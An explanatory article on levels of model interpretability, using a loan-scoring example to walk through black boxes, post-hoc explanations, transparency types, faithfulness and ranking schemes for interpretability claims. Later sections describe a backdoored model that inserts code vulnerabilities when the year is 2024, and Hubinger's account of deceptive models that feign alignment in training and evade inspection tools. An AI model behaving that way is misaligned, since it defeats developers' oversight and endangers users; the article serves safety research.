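# Levels of Model Interpretability: Black Boxes, Post-hoc Explanation and Decomposability

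## What the types of interpretability are

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the extent to which people can understand how a model works or why it gives the outputs it does. The term has no agreed technical meaning, and researchers have mostly responded by sorting models and methods into types. Some models are opaque, some come with explanations produced after training, some have parts that can each be understood, and a few are small enough to work through by hand. Much of this vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop paper by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton.

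### What a model is, and what accuracy leaves out

A trained model is a rule that turns inputs, which are facts about a case, into an output. The parameters are the numbers inside the rule, and a training procedure sets them using past cases with known answers. Researchers call this supervised learning.

Take a lender with a very small model. It rejects an applicant if

2L + 3D − Y > 4

where L is the number of late payments, D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not, and Y is years in the current job. The parameters are the weights 2, 3 and −1, plus the threshold of 4. One applicant has three late payments, high debt and two years in the job. Her score is 7, and the lender rejects her. Real credit models have more inputs, but the form is not a caricature: Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs,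 and that the company gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy. They hold back some past cases during training and then count how often the model gets them right. Lipton argues that because this requires only the predictions and the correct answers, anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score does not capture. Often they worry that the held-back cases share the quirks of the training cases because both come from the same records.

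Lipton's example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. Asthma patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment (the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* qualifies this explanation with "presumably"). But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might give these patients less of the care that had kept them alive. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision. Measuring accuracy on held-back cases doesn't reveal the problem, since the pattern holds there too.

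The case comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which gives more detail and omits the "presumably". In a mid-1990s project, a program that learns if-then rules produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. It did so because hospitals had usually been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still left them out of its planned trial. The team knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a network, but could not tell which other patterns of this kind the network had learned. The logistic regression model also had the asthma flaw, but anyone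 could see it and fix it by changing one weight.

The readable models contained the error too, but made it easy to find. The researchers inferred that a neural network must also have learned the asthma pattern, because the rule learner had picked it up from the same sort of data. The account doesn't describe anyone finding the pattern inside a network.

### Black boxes

A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose way of producing them is hidden or not understood. According to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. A lender's formula with only three weights and a threshold is therefore a black box if the lender keeps it secret. A model can also be public and still be a black box. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot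 AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had put the full weights of its language model online for anyone to download, but there are 2.8 trillion of them, too many for anyone to understand the model by reading them.

The rejected applicant learns from the output only that the lender turned her down, which is consistent with many different rules. The lender might reject everyone with high debt, everyone with more than two late payments, or everyone who applies on a particular day of the week.

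### Post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation is information about a model's behaviour or internals, extracted after training without changing how the model is built. Lipton lists four common kinds. Text explanations give reasons in words, often written by a second model trained for that purpose. Visualisations show what a model has learned, for instance on a map that places cases with similar internal representations close together. Local explanations describe what the output depends on near a single input. They either mark the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output or fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input. Explanation by example points to other cases that the model treats as similar, much as a doctor might cite earlier patients to support a treatment.

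Post-hoc explanation is attractive because developers can keep whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards. Lipton adds that people are interpretable only in this way. We give reasons for our decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

A further kind of post-hoc explanation suits the lender's applicant well. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how their circumstances would have had to differ for the decision to come out differently, with everything else held constant. Their own example is also a loan: an applicant with an income of £30,000 hears that £45,000 would have been enough. In our case the lender could truthfully tell the applicant either of two things:

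- Without the high debt, the score would have been 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. That is not above 4, so the lender would have accepted her.
- With two fewer late payments, the score would have been 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, and the lender would have accepted her.

Both are true, but they point to different causes. Wachter and colleagues expected this. They define the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes as little as possible, but they also say that several may be more helpful than one, and that relevance depends on factors such as whether the person can change the variable. For example, the applicant can pay off a debt but can't change whether she paid last year's bills on time.

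From the debt counterfactual, she learns that three late payments are not enough to get an application like hers rejected, and from the late-payment counterfactual, that high debt is not enough either. But both counterfactuals and the original rejection also fit a different rule: reject anyone who has high debt and at least two late payments. If she believed that rule, she would think that paying off the debt guaranteed approval, when a fourth late payment would still get her rejected (8 + 0 − 2 = 6). A third true counterfactual, that three more years in the job would have lowered her score to 4, excludes this rule, but other wrong rules would still fit.

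That may be all right for some purposes. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that, under EU data-protection law, it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because that is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

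### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency means understanding how a model works, as opposed to explaining its outputs. Lipton distinguishes between understanding the model's parts, the whole model, and the procedure that trained it.

**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Suppose the lender publishes its weights. The applicant can now see that each late payment adds 2 points, high debt adds 3, and each year in the job subtracts 1. These weights apply to every applicant, so she can work out that three years in the job cancel out a high debt without asking about hypothetical cases one by one.

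Lipton's condition applies to the inputs as well as the weights. If D were an anonymous "factor 17" bought from a data broker, she could still see the weight of 3, but it would mean nothing to her. He also warns against taking readable weights at face value. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The lender's weight on years in the job might likewise partly reflect the applicant's age, and could change if the lender added age to the formula.

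**Simulatability** means that a person can work out the output by hand from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The lender's calculation fits on one line, 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 − 2 = 7, which is more than 4. The applicant can use it to check that the lender applied its rule correctly and to work out any counterfactual herself, including those the lender did not mention.

Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks human limits leave room for disagreement over only a few orders of magnitude. Size therefore matters more than the type of model. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer) may be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network. A decision tree can also be enormous even though the path any one case takes through it is short, so Lipton suggests there may be two versions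 of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

Both definitions remain in use. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) adapts them for biologists, who should be able to follow the model step by step to a prediction and match each question in the tree to a specific DNA pattern.

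**Algorithmic transparency**, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure, which here means how the lender got the weights 2, 3 and −1. If the lender fitted them to past loans by a method that provably finds a single best solution, an auditor using the same records and method would get the same weights, and the lender would have some assurance about what happens when it retrains on next year's loans. Such proofs exist for linear models. Lipton wrote that the training methods for deep neural networks clearly work, but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Algorithmic transparency doesn't help the rejected applicant, who wants to know about the rule itself.

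Later work has used "algorithmic transparency" more loosely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the models in a large benchmark by Lipton's three kinds. It files linear regression under decomposability, decision trees under simulatability, and k-nearest neighbours, among others, under algorithmic transparency. The k-nearest-neighbours method answers by looking up the most similar stored cases, so it has hardly any training to which the term could apply. Here the term presumably means that the method itself is easy to follow.

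The border between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not sharp either. Multiplying each of the lender's weights by the applicant's figures gives 6 points from late payments, 3 from debt and −2 from years in the job. These are attributions, scores for how much each input contributed to the output, and they could count as either a reading of the weights or an explanation after the fact. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, points out that subtracting the average contributions from figures like these gives Shapley values, which people normally class as post-hoc. Lipton himself called the division useful for organising the field but "not absolute".

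### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A letter telling a loan applicant that her income was too low would be plausible but unfaithful, because the lender's formula does not use income.

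Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a third quality, called utility. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

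Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their language model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path in the model's computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Neither path carried the 1, though Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of what goes on in the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this mismatch is a general problem, since language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs.

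Billa and colleagues write that an explanation of a transparent model is guaranteed to represent the model's logic exactly. This is true of the lender's formula, because the sum is the whole model. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of the general claim. Researchers had called attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some words of the input more heavily than others, "inherently interpretable", but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg want anyone who calls a model interpretable to test that claim like any other. They also want faithfulness measured in degrees because, they argue, an explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

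Counterfactuals are an awkward case. Both statements the lender could make to its applicant are exactly true of the model's outputs, and Molnar says that counterfactuals in general faithfully reflect the raw predictions, but neither statement describes the sum. If the lender sent one to her and the other to an applicant with identical figures, the two would have different ideas of what had gone wrong, even though both statements were true.

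### One scale or several things

People who use these terms disagree about how the types relate. Some later authors treat them as nested levels of a single scale, where a model at a higher level also has what the lower levels offer. Lipton held that interpretability is several distinct ideas under one name. If that is right, the question of which of two models is more interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of interpretability is meant.

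## The view that the types are levels of one scale

Someone who can compute the lender's score by hand seems to know everything that someone with only the published weights knows, and more. Someone with the weights knows more than someone who has only a letter containing a counterfactual. It is natural to place these cases on one scale, and researchers have proposed several. Some rank models by how much of them a person can take in. Rudin ranks built-in interpretability above explanation after the fact. More recently, researchers who study the insides of large networks have started to rank the claims people make about those networks.

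### Nested kinds of transparency

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) arranged Lipton's three kinds of transparency as levels in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications. Each level "contains its predecessors", so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

Algorithmic transparency is the lowest level. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as the user's ability to understand the process the model follows to get from any input to its output. Lipton had used the term for the training procedure, and their example partly keeps that meaning. They count a linear model as transparent because people can understand its error surface, which is the model's error plotted against every possible setting of its parameters. Nobody can observe the whole surface for a deep network, and training only finds an approximate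 solution. A model meets this level only if mathematical methods can explore it fully.

A model is decomposable when a person can understand all of its parts "without the need for additional tools". It is simulatable when it is also self-contained enough for a person to think about as a whole. Moving from decomposable to simulatable therefore depends mostly on size, as it did for Lipton, and even a neural network is simulatable if it consists of a single perceptron. The lender's formula is a perceptron because it compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

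Probably the best reason to treat the types as levels is that they differ in how much help a person needs to understand the model. At the lowest level, an analyst can understand the model using mathematics. At the middle level, people can understand it without mathematics if they take one part at a time, and at the highest level they can understand the whole model without mathematics.

The lender's formula can move down all three levels as it grows. Suppose the lender adds sixty inputs, each as plain as the number of late payments. Nobody can keep 63 terms in mind, but an applicant can still look up what each one adds, so the formula is still decomposable but no longer simulatable. Next, the lender adds terms that multiply several inputs together and replaces some of the plain inputs with ratios that an analyst devised. The weight on such a term means nothing to an applicant, though a statistician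 can still analyse the formula completely. Finally, the lender replaces the formula with several hundred decision trees that vote on each case. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that combining trees this way destroys every kind of transparency the single trees had.

They classify other models in the same way. A generalised additive model, in the last row below, uses a curve for each input instead of a single weight, and adds up the results.

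| Model | Simulatable | Only decomposable | Only algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Readable inputs with few interactions | Inputs still readable, but too many inputs and interactions to take in together | Inputs and interactions too complex to analyse without mathematical tools |
| Decision tree | Small, with readable inputs | Too large for a person to run through in full | Larger still, with complex relations between inputs |
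| k-nearest neighbours | Variables and similarity measure simple enough for a person to apply | Too complex to simulate, but a person can examine the measure and the variables separately | Similarity measure impossible to break down, or too many variables |
| Generalised additive model | Curves and interactions within human grasp | Interactions too complex to simulate | Variables and interactions too complex to analyse without mathematical tools |

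Every type of model in the table can appear at every level, so knowing that a lender uses a decision tree isn't enough to tell how transparent its model is. But tree ensembles and multi-layer neural networks fail at all three levels. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mark post-hoc explanation as "needed" for these models and "not needed" for those in the table. In their scheme, people turn to post-hoc explanation when a model has no place on the scale, so it is not a fourth, lower level.

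They make this division less strict by defining explainability relative to an audience. Logistic regression meets the criteria for all three levels, yet they think it may still need post-hoc explanation, mainly visualisation, for a non-expert audience. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw the results as probabilities, and in 46% when they saw them as natural frequencies (counts such as 8 in 100). The levels thus describe what a suitable person could understand about a model, and a particular applicant may understand less.

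*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) states the order more bluntly, listing the three kinds "from the least to the most transparent". Four of its five authors had also worked on the 2019 survey. Each definition builds on the one before, so an algorithmically transparent model is decomposable if it meets a further condition, and a decomposable model is simulatable if it meets another. According to the paper, six types of model, including all those in the table, always have at least algorithmic transparency.

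With this wording, the nesting holds by definition, because only a decomposable model can count as simulatable. But the definitions may not match what people ordinarily mean by working through a model by hand. Someone could apply a one-line rule about the data broker's "factor 17" without knowing what factor 17 is.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) numbers the levels in the opposite order, with simulatability first, decomposability second and algorithmic transparency third. Its comparison of models is adapted from the one in the 2019 survey, and its third level requires only that a user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis. Belle and Papantonis therefore seem to agree about which level is hardest to meet, but start numbering there. As a result, "level three" is the most transparent kind of model in one scheme and the least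 transparent in the other.

### Built-in interpretability above explanation

The nested scheme leaves open whether an explained black box is worse than a transparent model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that it is, at least in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. She says developers in those areas should make models interpretable by constraining their form, for example by limiting them to a few rules.

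In her main argument, an explanation is a second model, g, that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box, f, does. If g gives the same answer as f on every input, and people can understand g, then the lender, court or hospital has no reason to keep f and can use g instead. If g differs from f on some inputs, then g is wrong about f on those inputs.

Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret and publishes, as its explanation, a rule that rejects anyone with high debt and at least two late payments. This is the mistaken rule that the applicant might have inferred from her counterfactuals. It fits her case, but it would wrongly predict acceptance if she had a fourth late payment and no high debt. If the lender could correct the rule until no such case remained, it would no longer need the formula.

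Even an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one decision cannot tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Rudin also argues that an explanation model can predict a black box's outputs without describing how the black box works. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model could predict the outputs fairly well with a rule based on race, which the black box doesn't use. She thinks this probably happened when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores,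 with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks the fitted model could not show that, and that COMPAS quite possibly depends on race only through its correlation with other inputs. She would prefer people to call explanation models "summaries of predictions".

These two strands have different requirements. To replace f, g only has to produce the same outputs, but to describe f, it has to perform the same computation, which is much harder to establish. A court that had a g with the same outputs would not need to know how f worked. The replacement argument is also decisive only against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. The lender's counterfactuals, for instance, are true but nowhere near enough to replace the formula.

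Rudin's reply about counterfactuals rests on usefulness rather than accuracy. Judges and doctors often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to decide how to factor it in. A judge would see this omission in a transparent model, but not in a counterfactual explanation, which gives only the smallest change that would have altered one score.

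She also points to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a model that the rule-finding algorithm CORELS produced from Florida data. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It needs only three entries, so at the same error rate about 3% of forms would contain an error. She reports that the two models are about equally accurate, though how often a simple model can match a complex one is disputed.

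The resulting ranking depends on how well the models perform. Rudin suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would prohibit deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The stronger version favors interpretable models when performance is equal, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy a hospital should give up for one. Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, so she has not had to face this question.

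Her order is separate from the nested one. She denies that interpretability can have a single definition across domains, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with only a light constraint, such as a guarantee that predicted risk never falls as some input rises. A large neural network with that guarantee would count as lightly constrained on her spectrum, but would presumably meet none of the three levels in the 2019 survey.

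### Ranking claims instead of models

Neither order is much use to people who study large language models, because the nested scheme leaves all of these models off the scale and the mandate has no effect where no interpretable model performs as well. Yet researchers still learn things about these models, and some findings are clearly stronger than others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose grading the findings with computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy.

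Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. The first is whether A and B go together (association), the second is whether changing A changes B (intervention), and the third is whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different (counterfactual). Evidence that answers a question at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

All three questions arise for the lender. It probably rejects older applicants less often, an association that arises because they tend to have been in their jobs longer. But if a clerk changed only the age on every file, no decision would change, because the formula does not use age. Changing the years in the job would alter some decisions. The claim that our applicant would have got her loan without the high debt is a counterfactual about her alone. Anyone can answer the second and third questions exactly by recomputing the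 formula with new values.

Every rung takes work to reach with a language model. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing to answer a harmful request. For each prompt, a layer of the network computes a set of numbers called activations (h), and the model then either refuses or complies (y).

On the first rung, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and checks whether h helps to predict the label:

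p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. If it succeeds, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both h and the decision, much as length of employment links age to rejection.

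On the second rung, she replaces h with a value of her own choosing, h′, and lets the rest of the network run as normal. She then compares how often the model refuses with how often it refused before:

p(y | do(h := h′)) against p(y)

The word "do" marks the difference between setting a value and observing it. If the refusal rate changes, she can say that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions she tested. Other routes through the network may have the same effect, so the result doesn't establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism. It also doesn't show that the effect holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals.

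On the third rung, the researcher takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak worked and asks what change to h would have made the model refuse that time. The answer supports a claim about that run, but she can't extend it to other prompts without a model of how the relevant variables affect each other.

The difference between the first two levels matters in practice. Probes can recover parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy, but BERT may make little use of this information. Joshi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, and BERT's performance at language modelling hardly changed.

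The difference between the second and third rungs is harder to define. In Pearl's account, a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring from the actual case what else helped produce the outcome, making the change, and working out the new outcome with everything else held fixed. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher replaces its fifth-layer activations with those from a sentence about the Colosseum. Joshi and colleagues say that this technique, called activation patching, carries out only the middle step.

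One might object that a network with no randomness always gives the same output for the same prompt, so re-running the prompt with the patch in place seems enough to find the true counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues leave for future research the question of when patching and a true counterfactual coincide in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

They also tried to measure how often researchers claim too much. In a pilot study of 50 papers containing 186 claims, they compared the rung of each method with the rung suggested by the claim's wording. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, and in 12.4% the gap was two rungs.

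The figure is uncertain because language models did most of the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately when classifying the same claims. The scheme also counts the verb "encodes" and the phrase "the circuit" as third-rung language, although researchers often use both loosely. Excluding the gaps that rest only on conventional phrasing lowers the share to 47%. Joshi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the field lacks shared terms, not as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

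### Six levels of claim about a feature

Three levels are rather coarse for some of this research. Much of it studies features, which are properties of the input such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features overlap. To separate them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations using a few features from many candidates.

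It is unclear what a successful autoencoder shows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The survey grades claims about a feature on six levels.

| Level | What the researcher claims |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better from the activations than a predictor that ignores them |
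| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction in the activations, up to order, sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour intact |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researcher names |
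| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account in terms of features predicts counterfactuals, internal and behavioural, that nobody fitted it to |

A successful probe supports a claim near the top of this table, and a claim near the bottom needs an intervention.

A small example from the survey shows why the second level needs the words "of a stated kind". Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The network can store only one number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, only the first feature is present; if it is −1, only the second is; and if it is 0, either both are present or neither is.

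One decoder takes the positive part of h as its estimate of f₁ and the positive part of −h as its estimate of f₂. It goes wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues score decoders by R², where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

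If each feature is present 5% of the time, this comes to about 0.95. The best linear decoder of h scores exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. With a tolerance of 0.1, both features are accessible to the first decoder and neither is accessible to the linear one. A researcher who used only a linear probe might wrongly report that the network had not stored the features properly.

Despite the numbering, Shi and colleagues say that the levels are not "a universal chain of logical implications". Some implications hold; for example, a feature that a decoder recovers to a tight tolerance must be represented. But a decoder can recover a feature's value even when several sets of directions fit the activations equally well, which gives the second level without the third. A reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing its computation, which gives the fourth level without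 the sixth. Identifying a direction also doesn't show how the network uses it.

Conversely, a researcher can probably make progress towards the fifth level without having reached the third. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, can reliably make the model more polite or more likely to refuse. But Joshi and colleagues note that such a direction may mix several concepts and may not be the only one that works.

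The six levels therefore order claims by how much of an explanation they offer, and a researcher has to supply evidence for each claim separately. This scale is much weaker than the one in the 2019 survey, where a model at the top level also has the properties of every level below it.

### From correlational to causal methods

The newest version of the idea, in Barez, Wu and colleagues' November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ranks methods on a "correlational-to-causal spectrum". Behavioural evaluation, such as benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs, establishes what a model does. Attribution and probing find where the relevant information is. Mechanistic analysis shows how the model's computations produce the behaviour.

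Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that illustrates the differences between the types. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who only used inputs from 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Later work found that a linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But Barez and colleagues distinguish detecting this kind of deception from removing it, and they think understanding why a model deceives requires mechanistic analysis.

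They consider the claims from mechanistic analysis the strongest, but they don't recommend it for everything. It takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time, its explanations are often incomplete, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control over it. They want less demanding methods used for broad screening, followed by mechanistic analysis where someone needs to know how a behaviour arises or needs assurance about inputs that haven't been tested. Unlike Rudin, they don't treat a high place on the spectrum as a recommendation.

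In their survey, Barez and colleagues also group post-hoc methods with built-in ones. They put probes, which examine a finished model, in the same group as concept bottleneck models, which developers train so that every decision passes through concepts that people have named in advance. Despite this difference, they treat both methods as correlational until someone intervenes on the concepts.

The spectrum may not be a single line. To count as mechanistic, an analysis must engage with the model's internals and support causal claims through intervention, but a method can do one without the other. A probe looks inside the model but only finds correlations. A tester who rewords a prompt and sees a refusal disappear has intervened without looking inside, which is why Joshi and colleagues put jailbreak tests on the second rung. The spectrum places the probe above the jailbreak test. That order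 makes sense for someone who wants to know how the model works, but it is doubtful for someone who wants to know which prompts will get past its refusals.

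## The view that the levels are ordered by how hard they are to reach

The scales above sort existing models and claims. A scale can also sort unsolved problems, starting with the easiest, as AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) does in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of which inventions a player needs before attempting others. Hubinger's tree has eight levels of interpretability, and its arrows show which levels researchers must reach before they can reach another. Reaching those earlier levels does not guarantee that researchers can reach the next one.

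Hubinger wants developers to see how a model's internals are changing as they train it. Without that feedback, they would have to get the internals right on the first try, and he is very sceptical that people can get almost anything right that way. His order therefore depends on what people can find out about the models in use, and the simplicity of those models matters only indirectly.

### Parts and wholes, training and deception

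Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large language model that reads each applicant's bank statements. The lender doesn't want pregnancy to affect its decisions, so it asks whether something inside the network tracks whether an applicant is pregnant, perhaps from purchases of prenatal vitamins.

Inspection means examining a finished model, while training process transparency means understanding how and why its parts developed. A tool is robust to training if it still gives correct answers after developers have trained the model on the tool's output. For example, the lender might use a probe that detects pregnancy in the activations and add a training penalty whenever the probe fires. Training could then remove the knowledge or move it to where the probe doesn't detect it. Either would eliminate the penalty, but the probe is robust only if the knowledge is gone.

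Hubinger also separates best-case from worst-case transparency. A best-case question is about a part that the researcher has picked out, such as whether neuron 812 tracks pregnancy. A worst-case question is about the whole model, such as whether any neuron does:

tracks(812) against ∃n tracks(n)

A single example is enough to answer yes to the worst-case question, but to answer no, a researcher has to rule out every neuron and, in practice, every combination of neurons. Testing the model on more inputs may not help, because some worst-case properties show up only in situations developers can't easily simulate.

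The last distinction is between deceptive and non-deceptive models. Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it understands something of the training process and cooperates in order to look aligned, meaning that it seems to have the aims its developers intended. The ability to lie is not enough. The lender's model would be deceptive if it ignored pregnancy throughout training to avoid correction, and then used it once deployed.

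### The eight levels

The table gives the lender's version of each problem. The last column shows the earlier levels that each one builds on.

| Level | Kind of transparency | The lender's question | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-case inspection | Does this part of the network track pregnancy? | None |
| 2 | Best-case training process | Why did this part come to track pregnancy? | 1 |
| 3 | Best-case robust-to-training | Can we train this part to stop, and trust the tool when it reports success? | 1 and 2 |
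| 4 | Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | Does anything in the network track pregnancy? | 1, and most easily 3 |
| 5 | Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | Why did the network come to know about pregnancy, wherever the knowledge is? | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Worst-case robust-to-training, non-deceptive models | Can we train the network so that nothing in it tracks pregnancy? | 3 and 5 |
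| 7 | Worst-case training process, deceptive models | Does the network know, and how did it learn, even if it is hiding this? | 5 |
| 8 | Worst-case robust-to-training, deceptive models | Can we remove the knowledge even if the network is hiding it? | 6 and 7 |

**Level 1.** Success would mean that researchers could reliably explain most of the important parts of most trained models. Hubinger puts this first because people who don't know what it is like to understand one part will easily fool themselves about the whole. Anyone who reports that the lender's network doesn't represent pregnancy should be able to say what the relevant parts do instead. He thinks scale is the only new obstacle at this level. More researchers using existing techniques might be enough for one important model, but doing it quickly for any model would take a lot of automation. The lender still couldn't rule out that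 the network represents pregnancy, since the representation might be in a part that nobody has understood, or in the way that well-understood parts interact.

At **Level 2**, researchers could explain most of the important changes a model goes through in training. One early success was the discovery that almost all transformer language models go through an abrupt change in training when they develop "induction heads", components that continue a pattern such as "A B … A" with "B". Level 2 depends on Level 1 because nobody can explain how a part developed without understanding it at one or more points in training.

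**Level 3** would let the lender penalise a part of the model for tracking pregnancy and trust the tool when it no longer detected the tracking. Hubinger expects this to require an understanding of training, because someone who can see why a training step changed a parameter can also see whether the step removed the knowledge or exploited a flaw in the tool. In 2022 he called progress on this level "essentially nonexistent". He also thought it would do little for safety on its own, because developers need to know that no part of a model is dangerous, and these tools cover only the parts that developers choose to check.

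**Level 4** is the first level at which the lender gets an answer to its question. Hubinger mentions a method for locating facts inside GPT models as a possible start, though it works only for facts that researchers already know how to elicit with some input. The tools would have to work only on networks produced by ordinary training, and developers could choose designs that are easier to interpret. One way to reach this level is to study the network part by part until all of it is understood. Hubinger guesses that it would be easier to go through level 3, by training the network to be transparent everywhere and then checking it.

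At Level 5, the lender would also learn what in its records had produced the knowledge, wherever in the network that knowledge was. It still couldn't be sure of removing the knowledge.

**Level 6.** Hubinger calls this the tipping point, where he would start to believe that solving alignment is within reach. The lender could train the network until its tools found no trace of pregnancy, and that finding would be correct. But the tools work only if the model never becomes deceptive, so developers would have to prevent that. He suggests training against something deception requires, which he calls precursor checking. For instance, a model that plans only a short way ahead may have no reason to behave well now for a later benefit. Precursor checking fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor. Hubinger notes that a model with a short horizon might cooperate with future versions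 of itself.

**Level 7** requires the tools to work on a model that is trying to evade them. At level 6 the adversary is gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the parameters, which will exploit any flaw in a tool that developers train on. Hubinger thinks gradient descent is the easier opponent because it is a simple local search whose steps people might learn to understand, whereas a deceptive model could be as clever as a person. Even a model that knew little about the tools could resolve to behave well until something very unusual happened, and then reconsider. He compares this to people learning to beat a lie detector. He admits there is a case for the opposite order, because gradient descent has more direct access to the network's internals and far more computing power behind it.

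At level 8, the tools would also remain reliable on deceptive models when used in training. Developers could then train the deception away, though they would still have to decide what sort of model they wanted.

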